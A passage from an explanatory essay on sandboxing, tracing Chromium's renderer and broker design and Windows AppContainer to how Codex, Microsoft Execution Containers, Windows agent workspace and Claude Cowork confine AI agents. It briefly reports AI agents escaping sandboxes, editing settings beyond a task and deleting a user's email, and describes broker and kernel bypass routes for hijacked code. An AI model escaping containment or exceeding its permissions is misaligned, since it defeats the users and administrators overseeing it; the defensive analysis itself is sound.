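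The permission is broader than the user might expect. It belongs to the whole renderer rather than to the webmail site, and it lasts until that renderer closes. A hijacked renderer could therefore send the photograph to a different site.

To download a file, the renderer gives the browser process the file's web address. The browser process fetches the file and writes it to a designated download folder, so the renderer never needs permission to write there. The browser process also rejects some dangerous file names, such as `Desktop.ini`, which the Windows desktop reads as a settings file.

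The browser process applies similarly simple rules to other requests. It fetches ordinary web addresses for any renderer but refuses most addresses that refer to files on the user's disk. It can enforce these rules without interpreting the page.

### How many known flaws the design would have contained

Barth and colleagues tested their design against the 129 security flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. For each flaw, they worked out which part of Chromium would have contained the faulty code. For 87 of them, it was the renderer. They divided the 54 most serious flaws, which let an attacker run any code, as follows.

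| Browser with the flaw | In the renderer | In the browser process | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Firefox | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Safari | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 38 (70.4%) | 11 (20.4%) | 5 (9.3%) |

In the 38 renderer cases, the sandbox would have confined the attacker's code. The 11 flaws in the browser process would have given the attacker the user's full authority. Eight of them arose because the browser passed data to the operating system without checking it properly. In one, the browser mishandled a web address that it passed to the Windows function for opening files and programs. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped much with these eight flaws, because some part of the browser has to make calls to the operating system. Of the five unclassified flaws, four involved ActiveX controls and one had too little public information to classify.

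People who had worked on Chromium estimated the 70 percent figure from past flaws in other browsers. The estimate assumes that the attacker has no second flaw that allows escape from the sandbox. Barth and colleagues also warned that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, since one published Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs.

After building the sandbox, the researchers discovered a flaw in Chromium itself that tested the sandbox more directly. A malicious page could instruct the renderer to insert the contents of another address, and the renderer passed the request to the browser process without checking it. The browser process blocked the researchers' attempt to read a password file this way because the address referred to the local disk. But when they used another website's address, it fetched the page, and the attacker could read it.

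In 2008, Chrome's sandbox protected the computer much better than it protected the user's online accounts. The design did not aim to protect those accounts from an attacker who controlled the renderer. The renderer itself enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data, so the attacker could ignore it and obtain the user's cookies for every site and the passwords saved in the browser. Chrome later reduced this risk with Site Isolation, which puts different sites in different processes.

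### AppContainer and declared capabilities

Windows 8 introduced a general-purpose sandbox called AppContainer, which restricts both reading and writing. A process in an AppContainer can open an object only if the object's ACL has an entry that grants it access. The entry can name the application, all AppContainers, or a capability. In AppContainer, a capability is a named permission, such as use of the webcam, that a developer declares for a program and Windows represents as a SID in the program's token. Elsewhere in computer security, a capability is a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it.

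Internet Explorer 10 used AppContainer for a stricter setting called Enhanced Protected Mode. Microsoft's *Understanding Enhanced Protected Mode* lists three capabilities that a preview version declared for its web pages: connecting to the internet, finding the user's location and using shared certificates. Pages from the internet could no longer read the user's files, so add-ons now needed a broker to read protected files as well as to write them.

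The missing capabilities also restricted network access. Pages could not connect to other programs on the same computer, accept incoming connections or reach devices on a private network. The last restriction protected home routers, which hostile pages sometimes try to reconfigure, but it depended on how the user had classified the network in Windows. A member of the Internet Explorer team tried to demonstrate this protection at home and still reached the router, having earlier classified the home network as public.

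Few add-ons worked in an AppContainer, so Microsoft left AppContainer isolation off by default in the desktop version of Internet Explorer 10. If someone turned isolation on and then visited a page that needed an incompatible ActiveX control, the browser offered to turn isolation off for that site. Microsoft Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, did not support ActiveX and could run entirely in AppContainers.

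In 2017 the Edge team found that even an ordinary AppContainer gave web pages more access than they needed. Many Windows resources have an ACL entry that admits every AppContainer, because app developers rely on those resources. The team changed Edge's sandbox so that this entry no longer gave it access. That broke everything in the browser, so they added specific capabilities one at a time until it worked again. They then collected reports of refused requests from people testing early versions of Windows to find anything they had missed.

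By Microsoft's count, this change cut the sandbox's access to two large families of Windows programming interfaces by 90 percent, to events and symbolic links by 70 percent, and to devices by 40 percent. These figures describe how much an attacker could try to exploit, not how often attackers escaped before or after the change.

Chromium adds AppContainer to the renderer's existing restrictions and declares no capabilities. According to Chromium's *Sandbox*, this denies the renderer direct access to the network. The renderer, which displays web pages, therefore has to get every page through the browser process.

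Microsoft treats AppContainer as a stronger barrier than integrity levels. It lists AppContainer as a security boundary in its criteria for fixing Windows flaws, so it intends to repair serious flaws that let a program escape from it. The criteria don't list integrity levels, and anything unlisted is by default not a boundary. Microsoft now also offers AppContainer to ordinary desktop programs, whose developers declare the capabilities the programs need, according to its Windows security guide.

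### Attacks on the broker and the kernel

An attacker who takes over a sandboxed process usually needs a second flaw to reach the user's files. The broker is an obvious place to look for one because it has the rights that the sandboxed process lacks and must accept requests from it. Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Internet Explorer Enhanced Protected Mode Read-Restrictions Bypass Vulnerability* (2015) describes such a flaw. Code inside Internet Explorer's AppContainer could give the broker a file name that led, through redirections in the file system, to a different file. AppContainer's own rules had not failed, but the attacker could use the broker to get around them and read any file that the user could read.

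A broker therefore has to treat every request as though an attacker had written it. Microsoft advised that brokers for Enhanced Protected Mode should check each request against their own policy and confirm the action with the user before performing it. It also warned that writing a broker was a significant undertaking that required a thorough security audit. The Edge team reduced the number of brokers that web pages could contact and put some of the remaining ones, including the component that turns a page's scripts into machine code, in their own restricted AppContainers.

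The other main target is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which performs the access checks. According to Chromium's documentation, a bug in Windows could let malicious code bypass the sandbox, and there is no practical way to block all calls from sandboxed code to Windows services. Chromium does block the renderer from calling the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, so an attacker has less kernel code to search for flaws.

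### Why the split worked for browsers

A renderer turns data from the network into an image of a page, and it doesn't need the user's documents to do this. Browser makers could therefore remove nearly all of its rights without making it useless.

The remaining exceptions were few, and developers could list them before the program ran. Chromium's browser process fetches URLs, saves downloads, uploads files the user has chosen and handles a limited set of other requests. The Edge team could find out what its browser needed by trial and error because those needs are much the same on every computer.

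Handling exceptions well mattered as much as removing rights, because existing websites still had to work. Barth and colleagues compared Chromium with a version of Firefox that ran in a virtual machine and could not read the user's files, even pictures the user wanted to upload. The research browser OP supported neither uploads nor downloads, so it could not run Gmail properly. Chromium's designers accepted weaker separation between websites to keep existing sites working. Their browser passed 99 percent of 10,115 compatibility tests, and they manually checked the 500 most popular websites to find and fix problems.

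An AI agent has a similar division between its model, which reads strangers' text, and its harness, which holds the user's authority. How much this division protects the user depends on which requests the harness accepts. A tool that returns one day's calendar entries is about as narrow as Chromium's download function. A tool that runs any shell command gives a hijacked model everything the harness's token allows, much as if a renderer could make the browser process start any program. To limit the damage, a developer has to restrict the processes that run those commands, but these processes need access to far more of the user's files and programs than a renderer does.

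## Restricted tokens around a coding agent: Codex on Windows

On Windows, OpenAI's coding agent Codex confines its commands with restricted tokens, the mechanism DropMyRights used. Its harness runs with all the permissions of the developer's account and follows instructions from a model on OpenAI's servers to run tests, edit files or create Git branches.

In September 2025, none of these commands ran in a sandbox on Windows. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, published in May 2026 by OpenAI engineer David Wiesen, explains that users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or turn on a "Full Access" mode in which Codex ran everything without asking. Approving commands brought back much of the tedious work that people use an agent to avoid, while Full Access removed their oversight.

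OpenAI wanted a default between the two. Codex would read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user started it, and would have no internet access unless the user allowed it. Every process that a command started would inherit these limits. macOS and Linux have built-in tools that do this well, but OpenAI found no equivalent in Windows, so it built its own sandbox. More than 500,000 developers had joined the waiting list by the time the Codex app reached Windows in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex app lands on Windows after topping a million Mac downloads*.

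### Three Windows tools that did not fit

OpenAI first considered AppContainer, the sandbox Microsoft Edge uses. Wiesen describes it as strong isolation for apps whose exact needs are known in advance. Codex runs command shells, Git, Python, package installers, build tools and any other program the model chooses. A coding agent's needs, unlike a browser's, change with each project, so the agent doesn't meet the fourth condition for cutting a program's rights, at least not in the detail AppContainer requires.

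Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, can run almost any software and has a much stronger boundary. But Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the tools already installed, and a separate desktop would need its own setup and a way to pass files in and out. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

The third candidate was the integrity level, which Internet Explorer 7 had used for Protected Mode. Codex would run at low integrity, and OpenAI would relabel the workspace as low so that Codex could write there. Windows would block Codex from writing to the user's other files, and none of this would require administrator rights. But OpenAI needed a label that only its sandbox had, and all low-integrity processes share the same one. Relabeling a project for Codex would let all of them write to it, including any hostile program that someone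 had put at low integrity to contain it.

### A SID made for the sandbox

For the label, Codex uses a synthetic SID, which doesn't correspond to any real user or group but which Windows accepts in an ACL. Swift and colleagues' StockTicker was an earlier example of such a SID.

OpenAI called its first working version the "unelevated sandbox" because neither setting it up nor running it required administrator rights. It worked as follows:

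1. Codex created a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write`.
2. It added entries to the ACLs of the workspace, and of any other folders the user had listed as writable, that allowed this SID to write, execute and delete.
3. It added entries that denied the SID write access to three subfolders of the workspace: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`.
4. It started each command with a write-restricted token. The restricting list held `sandbox-write`, the SID of the login session and Everyone.

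The `.git` folder holds the project's history and can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. The other two hold settings and instructions for agents. If a hijacked command could change any of these folders, it could plant something that took effect later, perhaps outside the sandbox.

Windows applies the second access check to a write-restricted token only when a process asks to write. In the earlier notation, writing is limited to *R*(*T*) ∩ *R*(*Q*) and reading to *R*(*T*), which covers everything the user may read.

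### Four access checks

Suppose a developer starts Codex in a project folder and has full control of every file in the table below. The letter is in the developer's documents folder, outside the project, and its ACL grants access only to the developer.

| Request by a sandboxed command | Check with the user's SIDs | Check with the restricting SIDs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a source file in the project | Passes | Passes, because an entry allows `sandbox-write` to write | Allowed |
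| Write to a file in `.git` | Passes | Fails, because an entry denies `sandbox-write` write access | Refused |
| Write to the letter | Passes | Fails, because no entry names a restricting SID | Refused |
| Read the letter | Passes | Windows skips this check | Allowed |

The first check always passes because the token still contains the user's SID, so all the protection comes from the second check, which never applies to reading.

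Under the restriction in the second row, even a routine command to create a branch fails in the sandbox, because Git records the new branch inside `.git`. The agent has to ask the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

The third row also covers the Startup folder, where a browser started with DropMyRights could leave a program. A sandboxed Codex command cannot leave one there because the folder is outside the workspace and has no entry for `sandbox-write`.

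Having Everyone on the restricting list leaves a gap. If a folder's ACL lets everyone write to it, a sandboxed command passes both checks there, even when the folder is unrelated to the project. The *Windows* page of OpenAI's Codex documentation says that Codex may warn about such folders. It advises users to remove the broad permission where they can.

Codex can also cause harm through files that the sandbox is meant to let it change. A hijacked agent could alter a project's build script, and the developer might later run it with full rights. OpenAI's *Permissions* therefore tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package installation hooks as sensitive.

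The early implementation also had flaws. OpenAI's *Windows Sandbox Security Details* recorded 37 passes in 41 tests. In one of the failures, a sandboxed command got a program outside the sandbox to act for it, much like the luring attacks one of Howard's readers had asked about.

### Why the first design could not block the network

Wiesen lists four drawbacks of the unelevated sandbox. Adding ACL entries throughout a large workspace could be slow. The entries changed the developer's real files, although they affected only a SID that nothing else used. Changing the sandbox's rules meant rewriting those entries, whereas on macOS OpenAI could generate a different policy file. The sandbox also had weak control of the network. OpenAI accepted the first three drawbacks to get a sandbox flexible enough for an agent, but not the fourth.

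The write-restricted token limited which files a command could change but not where it could send data. Windows Firewall can block outgoing traffic, but creating its rules generally requires administrator rights, which OpenAI was trying to avoid.

Codex instead changed the settings each command received at startup so that common tools would fail to connect. Many programs read these settings to find a proxy, an intermediary for their web traffic, and Codex gave them an address where nothing was listening. It also caused Git to fail immediately when connecting over SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, and put dummy versions of the SSH programs where a command would find them before the real ones.

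These changes stopped a lot of ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls them "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Malicious code would do this on purpose, and some well-intentioned programs would do it because they have their own networking code.

OpenAI then looked for a firewall rule that would apply only to the commands Codex started. Each way of writing one failed:

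- **By restricting SID.** Windows Firewall cannot match a rule to a SID on a token's restricting list, so it had no way to recognize `sandbox-write`.
- **By program.** A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover Git or Python when Codex started them. A rule for `python.exe` would also block Python for the developer's own work.
- **By user.** Sandboxed commands ran under the developer's account, so the rule would have cut off the developer too.
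- **By port or address.** OpenAI wanted to stop all outgoing traffic from one group of processes, and a rule of this kind would stop one type of traffic from every process.

Of these, only a rule for a user applies to a command and every program it starts. To use such a rule, OpenAI had to run the commands as a different user, and it gave up its goal of avoiding administrator rights.

### Two accounts and a command runner

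The redesign, which OpenAI calls the "elevated sandbox", creates two local Windows accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from `CodexSandboxOffline` but does not restrict `CodexSandboxOnline`. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that Codex uses the online account when the user's settings allow a command to access the network.

An administrator has to approve a setup program, which does the following:

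1. It creates the synthetic SID and the two accounts, if they don't already exist.
2. It encrypts the accounts' login credentials and stores them where the sandbox accounts cannot read them. Otherwise, a command running offline might be able to log in to the online account.
3. It creates the firewall rules for the offline account, or checks them if they already exist.
4. It gives the two accounts permission to read many of the folders that the developer can read.

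Setup is a separate program, so the harness itself can keep running without administrator rights.

The new accounts made it harder to launch each command. OpenAI first planned for the harness to log in as a sandbox account, make a restricted copy of that account's token and start the command with it. Windows did not reliably allow the last step, probably because the exception that let DropMyRights start a browser covers only a restricted version of a program's own token. The harness runs as the developer, so the exception would not cover a sandbox account's token.

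OpenAI solved this with a small program called the command runner:

1. The harness starts the command runner under one of the sandbox accounts, using the stored credentials.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token. The restricting list again contains Everyone, the login session's SID and the synthetic SID.
3. The runner starts the requested command with this copy.

The runner restricts its own token, so the exception applies. The restricting list now controls where each command can write, and the account determines whether it can use the network.

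The separate account also removes the developer's SID from the sandboxed command's token, so the command should not be able to regain full rights through the developer's other programs. A browser running under DropMyRights could try to regain full rights that way.

Some companies forbid new accounts, firewall changes or the type of login that the sandbox accounts need, which blocks the setup on their computers. According to OpenAI, Codex can still run there in the unelevated sandbox as a fallback. Commands then run under the developer's account again, and the network limits are only advisory. By default, both versions of the sandbox now run commands on a private desktop, separate from the user's other windows, which DropMyRights did not do.

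### Compared with DropMyRights

| | DropMyRights, normal level | Codex, unelevated | Codex, elevated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is removed | Administrator rights, including 19 of 20 privileges | Writing outside the workspace | Writing outside the workspace, and network access under the offline account |
| What remains | Reading and changing all the user's files, and using the network | Reading the user's files, and using the network if a program ignores its settings | Reading most of the user's files by default |
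| Who sets the boundary | The user, from three levels that Microsoft defined | The user, by choosing the workspace and any other writable folders | The user in the same way, once an administrator has approved the setup |

The other tool removes administrator rights, but an agent on a current version of Windows usually has none, so Codex restricts the agent's ability to change the user's own files.

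This was practical because a coding project has a natural boundary. A developer who starts Codex in a folder has already shown where it should make changes, much as a Chromium user who selects a photo has shown which file a website may have. The sandbox can turn that choice into ACL entries before the first command runs.

DropMyRights also restricted the whole browser, while Codex restricts only the commands it runs. The harness keeps the developer's full token and decides how to start each command, so its role is similar to that of Chromium's browser process. The sandbox therefore doesn't protect the user from a flaw in the harness, or from a tool that acts without starting a sandboxed command.

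### Broad reading by design

OpenAI deliberately let Codex read almost every file the developer can read. Wiesen describes this as part of a default that balances safety with usefulness, and the redesign took extra work to preserve that access. By default, one Windows user cannot read another's profile folder, which contains documents, settings and saved keys. Moving commands to new accounts would by itself have stopped them from reading the developer's profile, changing the last row of the four access checks from "allowed" to "refused".

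The setup program restored this access by adding entries that let the sandbox accounts read the developer's profile folder, the Windows folder and the folders that hold installed programs. This could take so long that OpenAI made it run in the background.

Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 7 had made the same choice. Collin Jackson objected that an attacker could still read everything. His objection is weaker against Codex's elevated sandbox because its commands have no network access by default, whereas the browser was always online. If a hijacked agent reads a tax return through a sandboxed command, the firewall stops that command from sending the contents to a stranger. The firewall rule doesn't cover commands run under the online account, or the harness, which sends command output to the model on OpenAI's servers.

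Users began complaining about the new read permissions in February 2026. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* summarizes a GitHub discussion in which people reported that the sandbox accounts had gained read access to everything under `C:\Users` and, in some cases, to entire second drives. Some of these permissions remained after users uninstalled Codex. SSH on Windows refuses to use a private key that other accounts can read, so the added permissions stopped some developers from connecting to their servers.

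OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon, and that users who disliked it could switch to the unelevated sandbox. Switching would have avoided adding read permissions for the new accounts, but it would not have reduced what the agent could read, because unelevated commands run under the developer's account. Users would also have lost the firewall.

Later that month OpenAI made a narrower fix. *windows-sandbox-rs* (iceweasel-oai, 2026), a log of changes to the sandbox's code, recorded that setup would stop granting read access to the folder of SSH keys and a few other folders. The stated reason was that this access had caused problems with SSH, but the change should also have made the keys harder for a hijacked agent to steal.

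### Later limits on reading

OpenAI has since added ways to restrict reading, though commands can still read broadly by default. In March 2026, the elevated sandbox gained support for policies that let commands read only certain folders. In May, *feat(sandbox): add Windows deny-read parity* (viyatb-oai, 2026) added rules that stop commands from reading particular files and folders.

These read limits work only in the elevated sandbox. A write-restricted token cannot enforce them because its second check doesn't apply to reading. The elevated sandbox uses a separate account, so Codex can add an entry that denies that account read access without affecting the developer. If someone asks for such a limit in the unelevated sandbox, Codex refuses to run the command.

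Users set the limits in a permission profile, a named set of rules about files and network destinations. One OpenAI example denies read access to the whole disk, then allows access to the workspace and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. Another keeps the workspace writable but blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, because developers often store passwords and access keys there. A company's administrators can also decide which profiles employees may select.

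ACLs apply to actual files and folders and can't match name patterns, so before a command starts, Codex searches for the files that match a pattern and adds a denial to each one. A matching file that appears after the search isn't protected. Users may also have to limit how many levels of folders Codex searches, which leaves any deeper files unprotected. For an exact path that doesn't exist yet, Codex creates a placeholder and denies access to it, so that a command can't create the file and then read it.

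A strict profile can block something the task needs. When a command fails because it cannot read a folder, the user can type an instruction, provided by OpenAI, that lets later commands read that folder for the rest of the session. The user can therefore expand permissions as the work proceeds, but the process is clumsier than Chromium's file picker. The user has to work out from the failed command which folder was blocked, then grant access to the whole folder even if the task needs only one file.

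In September 2026 OpenAI added a third option for Windows, Microsoft Execution Containers, which Codex uses only if the user selects it, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026).

Permission profiles apply only to the commands that Codex runs in its local sandbox. OpenAI notes that separate controls apply to other tools, including online app connections, browser use and MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. A profile that blocks every file outside the workspace therefore doesn't stop Codex from reading a copy of a blocked file through a connected online storage account.

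## Giving an agent its own account, container or virtual machine

A restricted token starts with all the user's permissions and removes some of them. A developer can instead run the agent under a different identity or in a different system, then grant it what the task needs. Codex's elevated sandbox does both by running commands with restricted tokens under separate accounts. Other agents run in their own Windows session or in a virtual machine with its own operating system.

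### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft offers several of these arrangements through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source toolkit for running untrusted code, such as commands that a model has written. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced it as a preview on June 2, 2026. A developer writes a policy for the code, and MXC translates it into the settings of whichever isolation method the developer has chosen. The policy covers:

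- **Files:** which folders the code may read, and which it may also change.
- **Network:** whether the code may make outgoing connections, and to which destinations.
- **Interface:** whether the code may open windows or use the clipboard and display.

In a sample policy from Microsoft, a Python command may read the installed development tools and write to temporary folders. It may not make outgoing connections, and it has 30 seconds to finish.

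Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), describes a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works, but it should not change them. Without a limit, the agent might edit those settings as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. An MXC policy can make the code writable and the settings read-only. The agent cannot edit the policy, so it cannot give itself more access.

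Tyler Holmwood examined the preview's source code and counted ten isolation methods, one of them only a placeholder (*MXC Internals*, 2026). They ranged from AppContainer, the sandbox that Edge uses, to complete virtual machines. In principle, a developer can move an agent to a stronger method and keep the same policy, but the methods differ in what they can enforce. On macOS, for example, MXC rejects rules that allow or block particular internet addresses, according to personal notes titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*.

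### Process isolation in the user's session

MXC's default method on Windows is process isolation, which keeps the command in the user's own session but puts it in an AppContainer. Microsoft recommends this for coding agents because it starts quickly, and GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, uses it. In the preview code that Holmwood examined, MXC started a command roughly as follows:

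1. It registered a name for the container, and Windows returned a SID. The same name produced the same SID on later runs.
2. It gave this SID access to the files and folders in the policy. Some versions of Windows had a built-in function for this. On others, MXC added entries to the files' ACLs and removed them afterward, keeping a record so that it could also clean up after a crash.
3. If the policy allowed internet access, it added the AppContainer capability for that.
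4. It created the command's process in a suspended state and applied the limits on the clipboard and other parts of the interface. Only then did it let the process run, so there was no moment when the command was unrestricted.

The new process also received a fresh set of environment settings instead of a copy of the harness's, so an access key stored only in the harness's settings did not reach the command.

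OpenAI rejected AppContainer for Codex because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance. MXC partly avoids this problem by building the container from a policy supplied at each run, so developers don't need a single list of permissions that covers every project. A person or program still has to write a policy that fits the work.

AppContainer also makes network access easier to control. Codex needed a separate account for this, but Windows Firewall can match a rule to an AppContainer's SID. Holmwood found code in MXC that used such rules to allow or block particular destinations for one container without affecting the user's other programs. However, Microsoft's documentation for the preview said that Windows did not yet support filtering by destination.

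### Session isolation under another account

MXC offers session isolation for agents that run many programs for a long time or need their own desktop. Logging in to Windows starts a session, which includes a desktop, a clipboard and a set of running programs. With session isolation, the agent has a separate session under a different account, so it cannot send keystrokes to the user's programs or read the user's clipboard. The first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop.

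A run in the preview went through these steps:

1. Windows created a new account for the agent.
2. MXC asked Windows to share the folders named in the policy with that account.
3. Windows started a session for the account and ran the command there, while MXC relayed the command's input and output.
4. When the work was over, MXC ended the session and deleted the account.

The second step is necessary because the new account has a different SID. By default, Windows denies the account access to the user's profile folder, the user's branch of the registry and any secrets that Windows has encrypted for that user. MXC doesn't have to remove this access, because the account never had it. Holmwood could not tell from the code what else the account could reach, because the part of Windows that creates the account was unreleased.

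Sharing a folder also shared everything inside it, so a careless request could have given the agent access to an entire disk. As a temporary measure, MXC discarded requests to share the top level of any drive, the Windows folder, the folder that holds all user profiles, and the main program folders. Codex users had complained about similarly broad access.

### From preview to general availability

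In June, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC configuration as a security boundary yet, because some policies the toolkit generated were known to allow too much. On Windows, developers also could not yet list folders that a command must never open.

Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on October 7, 2026 and declared it generally available. According to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), Microsoft supported process isolation on Windows 11 24H2 and later, but the methods based on very small virtual machines were still experimental. By then, Windows could also enforce a list of forbidden folders.

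Microsoft had removed the warning from the project's page the day before the release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* notes that the isolation methods did not change with it, and still treats MXC as protection more against accidents than against a determined attacker. General availability means Microsoft supports the product and intends to keep its interface stable, but it is weak evidence of how well the containers resist attack.

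Version 1.0 also has an audit mode, which records what a trusted program accesses and writes a policy from the result. The Edge team had used a similar method to work out which permissions its browser needed. Audit mode turns the sandbox off while it records, so it is unsafe for code that might be hostile.

### Agent workspace and the six folders

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced the agent workspace, a feature for ordinary users, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that operates Windows programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. The agent works on its own desktop in a separate session, under its own standard account without administrator rights. Microsoft compares giving this account access to files to sharing them with a relative or coworker who uses the same computer.

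Windows treats the agent as a separate user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known problem where shutting down the computer during an agent's task may trigger the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the machine. The agent can then run any program installed for all users and open folders that every logged-in account can open. It can also request access to six of the user's own folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

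At first, Microsoft's documentation implied that turning the feature on automatically gave agents access to these folders. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that Microsoft revised the page after the site asked about it. In preview versions of Windows from December 2025, each agent has its own settings page, where the user can set Windows to always allow access, ask each time or never allow it.

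The choice applies to all six folders together. A user who wants Copilot to sort holiday photos must also let it read and change everything in Documents, which may include tax returns and medical letters. Chromium's file picker, by contrast, gives a website only the file the user selects. This works because a website usually needs one file, while the user is there to choose it. An agent working in the background may need dozens, and asking about each would constantly interrupt the user. Letting the user decide on each folder separately would still have been a modest improvement.

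### A virtual machine for Claude Cowork

Containers and separate accounts depend on the Windows kernel to enforce their limits, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat either one. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over the system inside it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host computer. Models have sometimes left their sandboxes, which is one reason to put stronger boundaries around agents.

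Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this choice was based on who uses Cowork. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe to approve, but an office worker may have no idea what it does. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgment.

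The virtual machine runs Linux, even on Windows and macOS, and has its own files and processes. From the host, Cowork mounts only the workspace folder that the user selected and a folder called `.claude`. Mounting makes a host folder available inside the virtual machine, so changes there affect the real files. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the protected store where the operating system keeps passwords and keys. The virtual machine instead receives a token for that session with limited permissions. (This is a login credential for Anthropic's service and has no connection with a Windows access token.)

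Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would help if an agent began deleting files the way OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email. A company can also restrict which folders its employees may mount. Before checking a path, Cowork has to follow any links in it, because a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside it. A similar weakness once let attackers use Internet Explorer's broker to read protected files.

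In the first version, the harness ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands, so no part of the agent outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead has a process outside its sandbox that decides whether each command should run inside. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

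Cowork's harness originally ran inside the virtual machine, so if the virtual machine did not start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic moved the harness onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Now, when the virtual machine fails, the agent can still reply to the user and help find the fault.

Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That argument doesn't cover tools that act on the host directly, such as the local MCP servers that Anthropic also moved there. Anthropic moved them because updates to the virtual machine could break them, they were difficult to audit inside it, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases. It now treats local servers like any other software a user installs, and lets a company's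 administrators choose which ones to allow. A hijacked agent may be able to use such a server to do things the virtual machine would have prevented.

Isolation also hid the agent from the security software that many companies install, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This software could detect only that a virtual machine was running. Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterward, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

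The main differences between the three arrangements are these:

| | MXC process isolation | MXC session isolation | Cowork's virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity that runs commands | The user's account, with an added SID for the container | A separate Windows account | An account inside the Linux system |
| How the user's files become available | The policy lists their paths | Windows shares folders with the account | Cowork mounts folders |
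| Kernel | Shared with the user's programs | Shared with the user's programs | Its own |

Microsoft is also developing micro-VMs for MXC as a compromise. A micro-VM is a virtual machine reduced to little more than the code needs, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a complete one. According to documentation quoted in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, one of the two experimental versions begins running code in about 100 milliseconds and occupies about 100 megabytes. Microsoft sells companies Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the agent on a disposable computer in Microsoft's data centers.

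### What a separate identity adds

When an agent uses its owner's account, the system's logs usually attribute its actions to the owner. If a file disappears, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the owner or the agent deleted it. A separate account makes it possible to tell their actions apart, which Microsoft lists among the security goals for the agent workspace.

A separate account also lets an administrator write rules that apply only to the agent. Codex's offline account, for example, allows a firewall rule to cut off the agent without cutting off the user. Someone who suspects that an agent has been hijacked can also disable its account without locking out the user. Similarly, Anthropic can revoke Cowork's session token without affecting the user's own login.

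Windows checks a file's access control list (ACL) when a process opens the file, so removing the agent from the list blocks its next attempt to open the file but doesn't close it if the agent already has it open. To be sure the agent's access has ended, someone also has to stop its processes.

A record under the agent's name can show that the agent deleted a file, but not whether the user asked for the deletion or a web page injected the instruction. To find out, an investigator needs the agent's log of what it read and which tools it called.

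An agent doesn't need its own account for its actions to be attributed to it. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, with its processes and access tokens tagged as belonging to an agent. Companies that use Entra, Microsoft's identity management service, will be able to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, but in October 2026 Microsoft still described this Entra feature as coming soon.

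### Giving the user's files back

A new account or virtual machine is safest when it is empty, but an empty one is of little use to someone who wants help with their own documents. The user has to give the agent access to some of them, and the protection then depends on how many they share.

For example, the letter in the documents folder, used earlier to test DropMyRights and Codex, has an ACL that grants access only to the user. An agent with its own account fails the access check because its SID is not on the list. If the user then allows the agent to use the six folders, Windows gives the agent's account read and write access to Documents. The separate account then no longer keeps the agent from the letter, and a hijacked agent can read, alter or delete it just as the user could.

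A virtual machine also does not protect the files a user shares with it. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent could damage whatever is in the mounted workspace. Someone who selects one project folder limits the damage to that project, but someone who selects the whole documents folder, perhaps because preparing a tax return might require any of it, puts all their documents at risk.

Separate identities therefore meet only part of the fourth condition for cutting a program's rights, which is that someone can state in advance what the program needs. A new account doesn't help the user decide what the agent needs, but it does let the system reliably enforce the user's list. Omissions are also safer than with DropMyRights, because the agent can't access anything the user forgets to list. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

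The protection is also limited to the local computer. CodeReport Global points out that a local sandbox can stop a program from reaching an online service but cannot control what a logged-in account is allowed to do there.

### Principal or extension of the user

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should be a principal in its own right or an extension of its user, with the user's permissions. It suspects the answer may be a mixture of the two.

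Treating the agent as an extension of the user suits short tasks that the user supervises. A developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test expects it to use the developer's files and tools, and setting up a separate account would take longer than the fix. But an agent running under the developer's account starts with far more authority than it needs, and its actions are hard to distinguish from the developer's.

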